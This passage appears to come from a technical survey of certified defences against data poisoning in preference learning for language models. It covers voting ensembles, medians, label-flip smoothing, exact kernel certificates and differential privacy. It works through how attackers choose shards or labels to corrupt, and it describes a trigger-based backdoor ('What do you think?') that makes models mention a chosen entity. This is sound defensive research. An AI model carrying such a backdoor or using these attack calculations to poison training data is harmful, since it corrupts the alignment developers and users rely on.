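When there are more than two options, a plain majority vote ignores information from models that voted for neither of the top two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round. In the first round, each model votes for the option it scores highest. In the second, each model votes for whichever of the top two it scores higher.

If 20 models give 11 votes to A, 6 to B and 3 to C, A leads B by five, and the majority vote tolerates two changed votes. If the three models that voted for C all rank A above B, A wins the run-off 14 to 6. That is a lead of eight, so three changed votes cannot make B win the run-off.

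The attacker can also eliminate A in the first round by getting both B and C above it, which takes at least five changes here, or lift C past B in the first round and have C beat A in the second. The route that needs the fewest changes sets the certificate. If B's six supporters prefer A to C, the route through C takes many changes and the run-off improves the radius from two to three. If they prefer C to A, a run-off between A and C would be only 11 to 9, and Rezaei and colleagues' formula certifies just one change, fewer than the plain vote does.

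On images, the run-off usually increased certified accuracy, by up to 3–5 percentage points over a plain majority vote with the same ensemble. It required no extra training but slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. The run-off makes no difference for a reward model that ranks two responses, because both always reach the second round. It matters for generated text, where the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

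### Voting with reward models

The developer can certify a ranking by training one reward model per shard and having each vote for the response it scores higher. The same proof applies, but the vote gives only the order of the responses. The developer can also certify the size of the reward difference by taking the median of the models' differences r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Subtracting within each model removes the arbitrary constant in its scores.

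With 21 models, the median is the 11th value in increasing order. Suppose an attacker corrupts three shards. To raise the median as far as possible, they make three values that were below it enormous, so the new median is the old 14th value. Lowering it in the same way gives the old 8th value, so the median always stays between these two. If they are 0.2 and 1.1, the ensemble's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first response stays between 55% and 75%, and the order of the two responses cannot change. With a mean, a single corrupted model can move the result arbitrarily far.

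*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the general rule. If S is odd and n of the S values lie on the safe side of a threshold, the median stays on that side after up to n − (S + 1)/2 arbitrary replacements. In the example, 14 values are at least 0.2, so the median stays at or above 0.2 after up to 14 − 11 = 3 replacements. With the threshold at zero, the rule gives the same radius as a vote on the order.

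Hammoudeh and Lowd also relax the assumption that one changed item is enough to corrupt a model completely. Suppose it takes at least five changed pairs to move any of those 14 models below 0.2. The attacker has to move four of them, which takes at least 20 changed pairs, so the radius rises from 3 to 19. This larger radius requires a separate certificate for each shard model. In tests on ordinary regression and classification data, they could guarantee up to half of the predictions with 1% of the training data corrupted and up to 30% with 4% corrupted.

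No one appears to have published such a certificate for a reward model, by vote or by median. The nearest result, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), certifies a linear reward model, but it uses a different method and trains on numerical ratings of single responses instead of preference pairs. Researchers do use ensembles of reward models, but to stop a policy from exploiting one model's errors. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compares several of these ensembles, including a single network with many output heads that uses the lowest score. A poisoned pair can influence every head of such a network, so a vote among the heads gives no guarantee.

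Reinforcement learning needs a reward model to give each response a single score, but pairwise votes can form a cycle, with most models preferring A to B, most preferring B to C and most preferring C to A. The developer could instead take each model's score for a response, subtract its score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt, and use the median of the results. The limits on each median would still hold, but the limits on the difference between two responses' medians would be looser because poisoning can shift both.

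### Certifying generated text

A policy outputs a sequence of choices, and a certificate has to cover the whole sequence. *COPA* (2022) extended partitioning from classifiers to policies that learn from recorded behaviour, by assigning whole episodes to partitions. Ghitu and Wicker later applied it to text. Each shard model proposes the next token, the ensemble adds the token with the most votes, and all the models continue from the same text.

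A response is stable if no token can change, and valid if a listed harmful output cannot appear. These two guarantees can hold for different numbers of changed votes. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of an answer, with 11 votes for "Sorry", 6 for "I" and 3 for "Sure", which starts a harmful answer. Moving three votes from "Sorry" to "I" makes the count 8 to 9 and changes the token, so stability holds for at most two changed votes.

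Making "Sure" win takes more moves. The attacker should take votes from the leader, because each such move both raises "Sure" and lowers its strongest rival. After four moves, "Sure" ties the leader at 7 votes, with 6 for the third option. After five, "Sure" wins with 8 votes to 6 and 6. No other set of four moves would make "Sure" win outright, because it would have at most 7 votes and the other two would share at least 13, so one of them would have at least 7. Validity against "Sure" therefore holds for four changes, or for three if ties go to "Sure".

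In general, let v_t be the target's votes and v_c those of each rival. After m moves the target has v_t + m votes, and every rival must be left with at most v_t + m − 1. The attack needs the smallest m for which

Σ max(0, v_c − v_t − m + 1) ≤ m,

where the sum runs over the rivals. The left side counts the votes that have to come off the rivals, and the attacker has m to take. For m = 4 the left side is 5, which is too many. For m = 5 it is 4.

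Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), follows the same strategy. It lowers the leading rival to the level of the second, then both to the level of the third, and gives each released vote to the target. The indices in their closed formula are ambiguous. If the running total includes the target's original votes, the formula gives 7 for this example, which is not a safe budget because five changes suffice. Subtracting the three original votes gives the right answer, 4.

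For a longer text, the stability radius is the smallest radius at any position. As long as no earlier token has changed, every uncorrupted model receives the same text as before and votes the same way. An attacker needs to corrupt a shard only once to use it at every position, so the radii are not added together.

Ghitu and Wicker take the minimum for validity too, which is stricter than necessary for excluding one exact phrase. The attacker must win the vote at every position to produce the phrase, so one position they cannot win blocks it. However, validity covers only the texts on the list. A poisoned model might open with "Certainly" instead of "Sure", or give the same harmful advice in different words.

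Voting on every token is slow because all the models must finish one token before any can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let each model write a phrase of several tokens alone, then hold a vote on the whole phrase. The same proof applies to phrases. Longer phrases require fewer votes, but the models agree less often, since two that agree on the content may differ in a single word. In tests with five-token phrases, validity guarantees were similar to those for single tokens at about a fifth of the computation. Certified robustness was higher for later phrases because the models tended to converge on the same boilerplate refusal, which counts as robust agreement even though it doesn't help a user with a legitimate question.

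### Several prompts at once

The certificates so far allow for an attacker who chooses a new set of poisoned pairs for each prompt. A real attacker poisons the dataset only once, and the best shards to poison for one prompt may be poor choices for another. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) uses this fact to certify a batch of classifier inputs together. Ghitu and Wicker adapt the method to several prompts or turns of a conversation.

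Their certificate comes from an optimisation problem in which the attacker picks K shards to close the vote margin on as many prompts as possible. If A(K) is the largest share of prompts the attacker can reach this way, at least a share 1 − A(K) must keep its original output. The printed theorem instead guarantees the share A(K), which contradicts the optimisation problem. Since A(0) = 0, the theorem would guarantee nothing when no shards are attacked, and its guarantee would grow with K. The printed constraints also reverse a condition by stopping the attacker from using shards that do not yet vote for the target, whereas the proof excludes shards that already do. With both errors corrected, the problem agrees with the proof.

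### Results on preference data

Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into 20 shards and used them to train three small open models with DPO. They measured the share of prompts with a certified first token and a "horizon", which for stability is the average number of opening tokens that no attack can change. They tested budgets of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The stability results for three of these budgets were as follows.

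| Model | Method | First token stable, k = 1 / 5 / 9 | Stable tokens, k = 1 / 5 / 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Majority | 95% / 70% / 46% | 6.1 / 1.4 / 0.5 |
| | Run-off | 100% / 96% / 62% | 8.1 / 3.7 / 0.8 |
| | Collective | 95% / 72% / 46% | 7.3 / 1.8 / 0.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | Majority | 86% / 45% / 10% | 5.8 / 1.3 / 0.3 |
| | Run-off | 100% / 91% / 42% | 8.3 / 3.2 / 0.8 |
| | Collective | 88% / 54% / 9% | 7.0 / 1.6 / 0.3 |
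| Qwen1.5-4B | Majority | 92% / 67% / 23% | 6.3 / 2.1 / 0.5 |
| | Run-off | 100% / 95% / 54% | 8.0 / 4.5 / 1.3 |
| | Collective | 93% / 70% / 22% | 7.5 / 2.5 / 0.4 |

Nine changes is close to the limit for 20 shards. A majority vote survives nine changes only if at least 19 of the 20 models agree, which happened for 46% of the prompts with OLMo and 10% with Gemma2. Nine pairs are only about 0.01% of Anthropic's base dataset. Ghitu and Wicker count insertions and deletions separately, so replacing a pair counts as two changes, and a budget of nine covers only four replacements in general.

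The run-off's perfect scores at k = 1 may reflect a difference in counting. Rezaei and colleagues' certificate is the smallest budget that their proof does not rule out, so it is at least 1 for every prediction, even when the vote is close. If Ghitu and Wicker used that number directly, the run-off rows overstate the certified budget by one. Even then, the run-off would beat the majority vote on all three models.

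It is also not entirely clear which generator these figures describe. In Ghitu and Wicker's main text, the models vote on one token at a time, but the appendix describes generating each model's answer once and reusing it. If the vote compares separately written answers position by position, the proof still holds, but the winning tokens may not form a sensible sentence.

For validity, Ghitu and Wicker used the helpful but possibly unsafe response in each pair as the target. At each position, they gave the models the preceding part of that response and checked whether an attacker could force its next token.

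| Model | Method | First token valid, k = 1 / 5 / 9 | Validity horizon, k = 1 / 5 / 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | TPA | 100% / 99% / 55% | 20.8 / 19.3 / 9.2 |
| | TPA, collective | 100% / 100% / 99% | 26.1 / 25.0 / 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | TPA | 100% / 99% / 26% | 20.5 / 18.5 / 8.2 |
| | TPA, collective | 100% / 100% / 96% | 25.6 / 24.3 / 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | TPA | 100% / 96% / 39% | 25.4 / 21.8 / 8.6 |
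| | TPA, collective | 100% / 100% / 93% | 26.6 / 24.9 / 21.2 |

As the vote example would suggest, forcing a particular harmful token is much harder than forcing just any change. But the two tables are not strictly comparable, because Ghitu and Wicker sampled less randomly in the validity test (temperature 0.15 instead of 0.25). The validity horizon is also a weaker measure than it sounds. As printed, it is defined as the last position where the next harmful token is still excluded, so the attacker may be able to force the harmful token at earlier positions.

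The collective validity figures look too high. With Gemma2, TPA leaves 34% of first tokens uncertified at k = 7, so seven well-chosen shards could force the harmful token. An attacker with nine shards could often do so by choosing them at random. Suppose 13 models vote for one token and the rest split their votes among other tokens, with none voting for the target. Seven well-chosen shards would be just enough to force the target, while nine picked at random would force it about 90% of the time. Even for the vote count least favourable to the attacker that seven shards can overturn, the chance is over three quarters. Some single set of nine shards must therefore break at least a quarter of all the prompts, so a sound collective certificate could cover no more than about 75% of them, but the paper reports 95.5%. The figures for the other two models raise the same problem. Unless the two rows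 measure different things, the individual TPA results are safer to rely on.

### What happened under an actual attack

Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned about 10% of the preference data with an attack from *PoisonBench*. The attack trains a model to mention a chosen entity, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever a prompt ends with "What do you think?". They measured how much more often a model trained on the poisoned data mentioned the entity after this trigger than a model trained on clean data did.

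The ensemble did better than a single model in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four entities and two sampling temperatures. The largest effect on a single model was with OLMo and Tesla, where mentions rose by 49 percentage points, compared with 6 in the ensemble. For Qwen and immigration, the rise was 41 points in the single model and 3 in the ensemble. Gemma2 was less susceptible, with a rise of at most 13 points in the single model and under 2 in the ensemble.

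No certificate explains this result, because with 10% of the data poisoned, practically every shard contains poison and the attacker could influence all 20 votes. Voting may still have helped, since an entity appears only if enough models choose it at the same moment. But the ensemble's members may also have had too little training to learn the backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total number of training steps equal so that both methods used the same computation, which meant the single model received 5,000 steps while each member received 250 on its own shard. Training a single model for 250 steps on one shard would have separated the two explanations.

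The same concern applies to the certificates. Twenty copies of an untrained model would always agree, so they would have the largest possible radius despite having learned nothing from the preferences. A large radius is therefore valuable only if the ensemble has also learned what the developer wanted. Ghitu and Wicker's tables for this experiment do not compare the ensembles' helpfulness or harmlessness with that of a single model trained on all the data.

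### Accuracy and latency

They do report accuracy for another task, picking the right software tool for a request. This experiment used no preference data. It used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers. They split 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, 100 examples each. They trained each copy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

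With LoRA in every layer, the ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the data, just below the maximum of 250. With LoRA in only the last three layers, accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163. The comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much sharding reduced accuracy.

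Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers made this up to 5.9 times faster, because the models could share the computation in the other layers. Running all the models in parallel would cut the time to about 0.3 seconds but would need far more hardware. The delay would matter less for reward models, since they score responses during training, when no user is waiting. The developer would still have to compute S scores for each response instead of one.

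The radius was near its maximum in the tool experiment, which used supervised fine-tuning. With DPO, half of the first tokens had a majority-vote radius of less than nine out of a possible ten, and with Gemma2 less than five. This might mean that supervised fine-tuning is more stable than DPO, but the two experiments also differ in the base models, the number and size of the shards, and the task. Choosing among 150 tools leaves less room for disagreement than writing free text, where several openings may be equally good. Within the tool experiment, changing only which layers to train cut the radius by a third, so the radius depends on more than the training method. Testing the claim would require training the same models on the same shards, once by DPO on the pairs and once by imitation of the preferred responses, and comparing both the radii and the quality of the answers.

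## Are stronger guarantees possible when the attacker can only flip labels?

A guarantee based on voting among shards must allow for one poisoned pair giving the attacker full control of a shard's model. An attacker who writes the pair's text might gain that control, but flipping one label among hundreds usually has a much smaller effect. If the attacker can only flip labels, we can calculate how much each label matters and use this in the proof. On image data, such proofs cover many more flips than plain voting does with the same number of models.

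These certificates apply to reward models in principle, because a reward model sorts pairs of responses into two classes. The developer can put the two responses in an order that doesn't depend on the label, such as alphabetical order, and record a 1 if people preferred the first and a 0 if they preferred the second. A flip then turns a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Researchers have tested these certificates on images, graphs, film reviews and video games, but nobody appears to have computed one for a reward model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* lists earlier defences for learning from a fixed set of comparisons, but they address random errors and shifts in the data, not flips chosen by an attacker. Several groups have trained on preference data with differential privacy, which implies a certificate against poisoning, but they did so to protect the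 privacy of the people in the data.

### Adding random flips

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston et al., 2020) describes how to make a classifier less sensitive to individual labels by adding random label errors. In principle, the developer makes many copies of the dataset, flips each label in each copy with probability q, trains a classifier on each copy and takes the majority vote of their predictions. A few flips by an attacker then make little difference, because they are hard to distinguish from the random ones.

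The proof measures how far k flips can shift the distribution of noisy labels. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions with and without the attack is k(1 − 2q) log[(1 − q)/q]. If a share p of the noisy copies leads to the winning prediction, the majority cannot change as long as

k ≤ −log[4p(1 − p)] / (2(1 − 2q) log[(1 − q)/q]).

More noise makes the denominator smaller, which helps, but it also brings p closer to ½, which hurts.

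In the example of 60 wins to 40, with q = 0.05, A stays ahead of B in about 99.985% of the noisy copies. The formula gives 1.4, so it certifies one flip, although A stays ahead under any nine. The formula falls short because it uses only p and q, not how the labels determine the ranking, so it must cover every learner with the same p. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which takes longer to compute and certifies about twice as many flips. It certifies two in this example and four with q = 0.01, but certifying four requires the developer to show that the noise reverses the ranking in only about 3 copies out of 10 billion.

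For a large neural network, the only general way to estimate p is to retrain. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 reward models with q = 0.3 and they all rank A above B. The developer can be 99.9% confident that the noise reverses the ranking less than 0.7% of the time, and the formula certifies five flips. Each additional flip roughly doubles the number of models required, so certifying ten would take about 24,000. Each model would also be trained on data with nearly a third of the labels wrong.

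Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid retraining by fitting a linear classifier to fixed features by least squares. Its output for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ αᵢyᵢ, where the weights αᵢ depend on the features but not on the labels. It predicts class 1 if the sum is at least ½ and class 0 otherwise. Random flips turn this into a sum of independent terms with two possible values each, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits how often the sum lands on the wrong side:

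P(Σ αᵢyᵢ ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) · Π E[e^(−tαᵢyᵢ)] for every t > 0.

The developer only has to find the t that minimizes the right-hand side. This involves no sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty, not just with high confidence.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this on several datasets. On one with 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, 23 or fewer flips could change an undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of them. On CIFAR-10, it was correct and certified against up to 175 flips on half of the test images. Low noise worked best on the harder datasets. The only text dataset was a collection of film reviews, on which accuracy was about 79% even without an attack. They represented each review by the average of its word vectors and expected better features to help considerably.

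The same calculation could apply to a reward model if the developer froze the language model and trained only the last layer on its features, using least squares instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. As with voting, the guarantee fails if the developer has already fine-tuned the language model on the preferred responses in the same dataset.

### Finding the worst set of flips

When the output is a fixed weighted sum of the labels, the worst attack is also easy to find. The attacker flips the label that contributes most to the winning side, then the next largest, and continues until the prediction changes. This gives the exact minimum number of flips needed, and the developer doesn't have to add noise.

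Most training methods don't have fixed weights, because flipping one label changes how much the model relies on the others. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, deal with this for very wide neural networks. Their method relies on the neural tangent kernel, a number Q for each pair of inputs that measures how strongly a training step on one changes the output on the other. As the width of the network goes to infinity, training it with a common classification loss (the soft-margin loss) gives the same result as a support vector machine with this kernel. With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction for a new input t is the sign of

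Σ yᵢ αᵢ Q(t, i),

where training sets each αᵢ between 0 and a limit C. A small C corresponds to a strong penalty on large weights.

The attacker's problem has two levels, because each choice of flips leads to a different set of trained weights. Sabanayagam and colleagues reduce it to one level. The trained weights solve a convex problem, so a list of equations and inequalities describes them completely. With this list as constraints, a single program can search over the flips and the resulting weights together. Some constraints multiply a label by another variable, but a label has only two possible values, so a few linear inequalities can replace each product exactly. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

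The program finds the smallest margin that any k label flips can produce. If that margin is positive, no such attack changes the prediction, and if it is negative, the flips the program found are a successful attack. The certificate therefore covers every prediction that k flips cannot change.

The drawback is that the program is NP-hard and has three yes-or-no variables for every training label, so it is practical only for a few hundred labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on graphs, where the task is to classify nodes, usually with ten training labels per class. On a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML, one flip is 5% of the labels. With one flip allowed, the most robust architecture was correct and certified on 79% of the nodes, compared with 23% for a network that ignored the links between nodes. With four flips aimed at a single node, no prediction was safe. But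 when the attacker had to choose one set of four flips for 50 test nodes together, more than 40% of the predictions were certain to survive for every graph network compared.

For a network of finite width w, the equivalence with a support vector machine is approximate, with an error that shrinks roughly as ln(w)/√w. The equivalence also assumes that training starts from random weights, whereas a reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model. The certificate would not carry over directly to a reward model whose layers are all trained. But the same program works for a support vector machine with any kernel, so it would be exact for a frozen language model with a final layer trained on the soft-margin loss, if the dataset were small enough.

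### Making exact certificates scale

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) removes the hard part of the program by choosing a very small C. If C times the sum of |Q| along every row of the training kernel is at most 1, the outputs on the training data are too small for any example to reach the margin the loss requires. Training then raises every αᵢ to its limit C, whatever the labels are. The prediction becomes the sign of Σ yᵢQ(t, i), a vote in which each training label is weighted by its example's similarity to the new input.

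The weights are now fixed, so the simple attack is again the worst one. Suppose six training labels contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, for a total of 1.2. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping the largest lowers the total by 1.0, to 0.2, and the prediction survives any single flip. Flipping the next largest as well lowers the total to −0.6 and changes the prediction. The same method applies to wide networks trained with a squared-error loss, whose output is a fixed weighted sum of the labels for the same reason as in least squares.

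Mohgaonkar and colleagues then combine these certificates with voting. For each shard, they calculate how many flips it takes to make its model vote for another option, and they find the combination of shards that overturns the vote with the fewest flips. Hammoudeh and Lowd used the same idea for medians. When 21 reward models split 15 to 6, for example, plain voting certifies four flips. If the five majority votes that are easiest to change take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 flips, the attack needs 12 and the vote is certified against 11. With more than two options, finding the combination with the fewest flips is a knapsack problem, which is still quick to solve at this size.

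With CIFAR-10 split into ten shards, a plain vote could certify at most five flips, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 among the correctly classified images. Splitting the data into 1,000 shards reduced this to 173, because a single flip could then change the votes of many models. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. These figures are for squared-error training with a strong penalty on large weights. With a weak penalty, adding shards improved the certificates.

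A single model trained on all the data could do even better. On CIFAR-10, the support vector machine with small C had a useful certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles certified no image beyond 500 flips. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a single model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's was zero. Splitting the data may therefore waste robustness to label flips that a single model already has.

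These results probably apply more to simple, heavily penalised models than to neural networks in general. For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues put a wide network on top of features from a network trained without labels. The wide network had no nonlinear step, so it amounted to a linear classifier. They report that accuracy remained competitive despite the small C. Their certificates, like those of Sabanayagam and colleagues, are exact only at infinite width.

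This setup is close to a frozen language model with a linear reward on top. To certify one ranking, a developer would compute the similarity between the new pair and every training pair, then sort the contributions. This would take little computing for the 86,000 pairs of Bai and colleagues. But the radii might be much smaller than for images. Because annotators disagree so often, contributions from similar pairs would often cancel and leave a total that a few flips could reverse.

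### Differential privacy as a certificate

A training procedure is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probabilities of its possible results. This is meant to prevent anyone from inferring from a model whether a particular record was in the training data, but it also limits the effect of a poisoned record. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of trained models, the probability that training produces a model in that set differs by a factor of at most e^η, where η is the privacy parameter (usually written ε, which already denotes the poisoned fraction here).

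Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn this into a certificate by changing the clean dataset into the poisoned one a record at a time. Each step multiplies a probability by at most e^η, so k steps multiply it by at most e^(kη). Suppose that training on clean data produces a reward model with a certain preference reversed in 10% of runs. Poisoning k records can raise this to at most 0.1·e^(kη), which stays below one half as long as

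k < ln(5)/η ≈ 1.61/η.

With η = 0.1, most runs keep the right order under any 16 changes. With η = 1, the limit is one change, and with η = 2, the certificate covers none.

The guarantee applies to any property of the trained model, including "ranks at least 5% of these prompts the wrong way" or "contains this backdoor". The attacker may know the data, the training method and the noise distribution, but not the sampled noise, so the certificate is void if the attacker can predict the random seed. The guarantee also concerns probabilities over training runs, so an individual model may still be among the 10% that fail. To certify a fixed output, the developer has to train many models and take a vote over their outputs. If fifty models all agree, the chance of a reversal is below about 13%, with 99.9% confidence. At η = 0.1, that is enough to certify 13 changes.

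*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) compares three ways developers can add the noise: flipping finished labels at random, drawing each label at random so that answers with more support are more likely, and adding noise to the gradients during training. The first method, called randomized response, gives η = ln[(1 − q)/q] when each label is flipped with probability q, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothing is private in this sense. In the 60–40 example with q = 0.05, the privacy argument certifies two flips, as many as their tighter bound.

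Adding noise to the gradients usually gives a slightly weaker property, which allows each change to add a small amount δ to a probability as well as multiply it. In the example, a δ of 0.00001 leaves the limit at 16 changes. The difference matters more for outcomes that should almost never happen. Ma and colleagues show that an attacker can never reduce an outcome's probability to exactly zero under the stronger property, but a finite number of changes might be enough under the weaker one.

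### Labels, pairs or people

A private training method's certificate covers only attacks on the data that the method protects. If only the labels are private, k counts flipped labels, and the certificate does not cover an attacker who edits the text. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the whole record (the prompt, both responses and the label) because users may write about their health or work in their prompts. The certificate therefore also covers replaced records, each of which counts once toward k. If a method protects everything that one person contributed, k counts corrupt annotators or users.

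Broader protection requires more noise in training. Randomized response can't protect the text of a pair, so methods that cover whole records typically use DP-SGD, which limits the length of each pair's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

### Certificates for policies that learn from recorded play

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, computed certificates of this kind for policies, though not for language models or on preference data. For each of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, they trained 50 agents with noisy gradients on recordings in which every move came with a numerical reward. They certified the action that most agents chose in a given situation and, separately, the average score.

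The certificate for actions uses the same argument as the reversed preference. For the score, the argument is that if poisoning can at most halve every probability, it can at most halve the expected score. With a small δ and scores between 0 and b, the poisoned policy's expected score is at least

e^(−η)(J − bδ),

where J is the expected score after clean training and η and δ now refer to all the poisoned records together.

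The following results are for DQN, one of their learning algorithms, at the noise levels where its scores were closest to those of the voting method *COPA*. The radius is the average number of recorded games that an attacker could alter without changing the agent's action.

| Game | Score without noise | Score with noise | Radius with noise | *COPA* score | *COPA* radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
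| Freeway | 20.1 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | 385.4 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

The noise lowered the score by about a sixth in both games, but the radius was nearly six times that of *COPA* in Freeway and only slightly larger in Breakout. *COPA* used 50 shards, so its radius could not exceed 25, a limit that the privacy-based method does not have. More noise raised the radius in Breakout to 16.9 but cut the score to 268.4.

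Liu and colleagues also guarantee that the average score in Freeway falls by no more than half when 7.17% of the recorded games are poisoned, or about 70 out of 976. For *COPA* they give 0.008%, which would be less than a tenth of one game in this dataset. The ratio between the two percentages is not very informative, because the *COPA* figure presumably comes from a different dataset and *COPA* certifies the score of a particular playthrough instead of the average.

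### What privacy costs on preference data

To certify even 16 changes, a developer would need η near 0.1, and at that level randomized response flips 47.5% of the labels. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives an idea of how much this kind of noise reduces performance. It trained a reward model on privatised labels from Anthropic's preference data, used it to train the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, and compared the results with ordinary DPO. The table lists the scores, the share of labels that randomized response would flip, and the number of flips that the privacy argument would certify if the chance of a reversal were 10%.

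| Privacy parameter η | Labels flipped | Flips certified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 16 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 3 | 0.554 |
| 2.0 | 11.9% | 0 | 0.607 |
| none (ordinary DPO) | 0% | none | 0.704 |

The difference in training method may explain part of the gap to DPO. The figure of 16 flips is also optimistic, because reward models trained on nearly random labels would give conflicting rankings for most pairs, so few rankings would have a reversal probability as low as 10%.

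Privacy adds less error to the estimated reward if the developer collects the true labels and adds noise only during training. According to *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023), the extra error then shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηN), compared with roughly 1/(η√N) when each label is randomised before the developer receives it. With ten times as much data, the developer could therefore use a tenth of the η with the same extra error, and certify ten times as many flips. The certified fraction of the data would stay constant, which matters if attackers control a share of the annotators rather than a fixed number of labels.

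Which model receives the noise also matters. Cho and Sun add it only while training the reward model, and the guarantee also covers the policy because the policy uses the comparisons only through that model. In a test with 1,000 synthetic comparisons, η = 1 and a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy, their method closed more than half of the gap between the reference policy and the best one. Adding noise to DPO instead produced a policy much worse than the reference. With a weaker penalty, the two methods performed about equally well at this sample size. Cho and Sun also report better results than earlier private methods on Anthropic's data, using 32,000 training pairs and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. But at η = 1, a ranking with a 10% chance of reversal is certified against only one poisoned pair.

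*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that a private version of DPO can perform about as well as ordinary DPO on several benchmarks and model families. Its certificate would be useful only if η is small enough. Even a value that privacy researchers consider strict can be too large to certify more than a few pairs, because the factor e^(kη) grows exponentially with the number of pairs, k.

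Protecting everything a person contributed is even harder. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), summaries from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 won 39% of comparisons at η = 3 and 63% at η = 8. At η = 3, one corrupt user could make any result up to 20 times as likely. At η = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the certificate cannot rule out one user raising the chance of a reversed preference from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 2.

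## How far can flipped labels move a linear reward model or a DPO policy?

When a model is linear in fixed features, flipping a label changes its training gradient by a vector that the defender can compute before training starts. The defender can therefore bound how far any k flips can move the trained weights, and with them the rewards or the policy's probabilities. The resulting shift bound requires no random noise or second model.

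### The effect of one flip

A log-linear policy with fixed features φ and trained weights θ gives a response y the probability

π(y|x) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ·φ(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. A frozen language model with one trainable linear layer that scores whole responses fits this description. A language model with all its layers in training does not.

The feature difference of a preference pair is v = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). If the reference policy is also log-linear, with weights θ₀, the sums over responses cancel and the pair's DPO loss is

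−log σ(z), with z = β(θ − θ₀)·v.

The gradient of this loss is −β(1 − σ(z))v, so the pair pulls θ in the direction of v. Flipping the label reverses the signs of v and z, and the gradient becomes βσ(z)v. Both gradients depend on the current weights, but their difference does not:

βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv.

Flipping a label removes a gradient term with weight 1 − σ(z) and adds one with weight σ(z) in the opposite direction. The two weights always sum to one, an identity that Yang and colleagues proved and based their attack on.

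They also show that the identity holds for a linear reward r = ω·φ under the Bradley-Terry model, where a flip shifts the gradient by v. In the 60–40 example, which is the simplest case, the total loss has gradient 100σ(d) − 60, and changing one win for A to a win for B raises the gradient by exactly 1, whatever d is.

For a neural network, the shift is β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. That difference changes as the network trains, so a value computed at the start can't be relied on later.

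### From gradients to weights to probabilities

Let s = β|v| be the score of a pair, and number the pairs so that s₁ is the largest score. The shifts from k flips add up, and their sum is longest when they all point the same way. Under plain DPO, k flips therefore change the gradient of the average loss by at most

g = (s₁ + … + s_k)/N.

The trained weights then move by at most g/m, where m is the curvature of the loss, the smallest change in the gradient per unit change in the weights. Each pair contributes β²σ(z)(1 − σ(z))vvᵀ to the curvature. Flipping a label reverses the signs of v and z, which leaves this term unchanged, so the defender can calculate the curvature from poisoned data.

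In the 60–40 example, ten flips change the average gradient by 0.1. The honest count was between 50–50 and 70–30, and over that range the curvature σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) is at least 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The reward difference d can therefore move by at most 0.1/0.21 = 0.48. This bound is close to the true maximum of 0.44 because d is the only parameter in this example.

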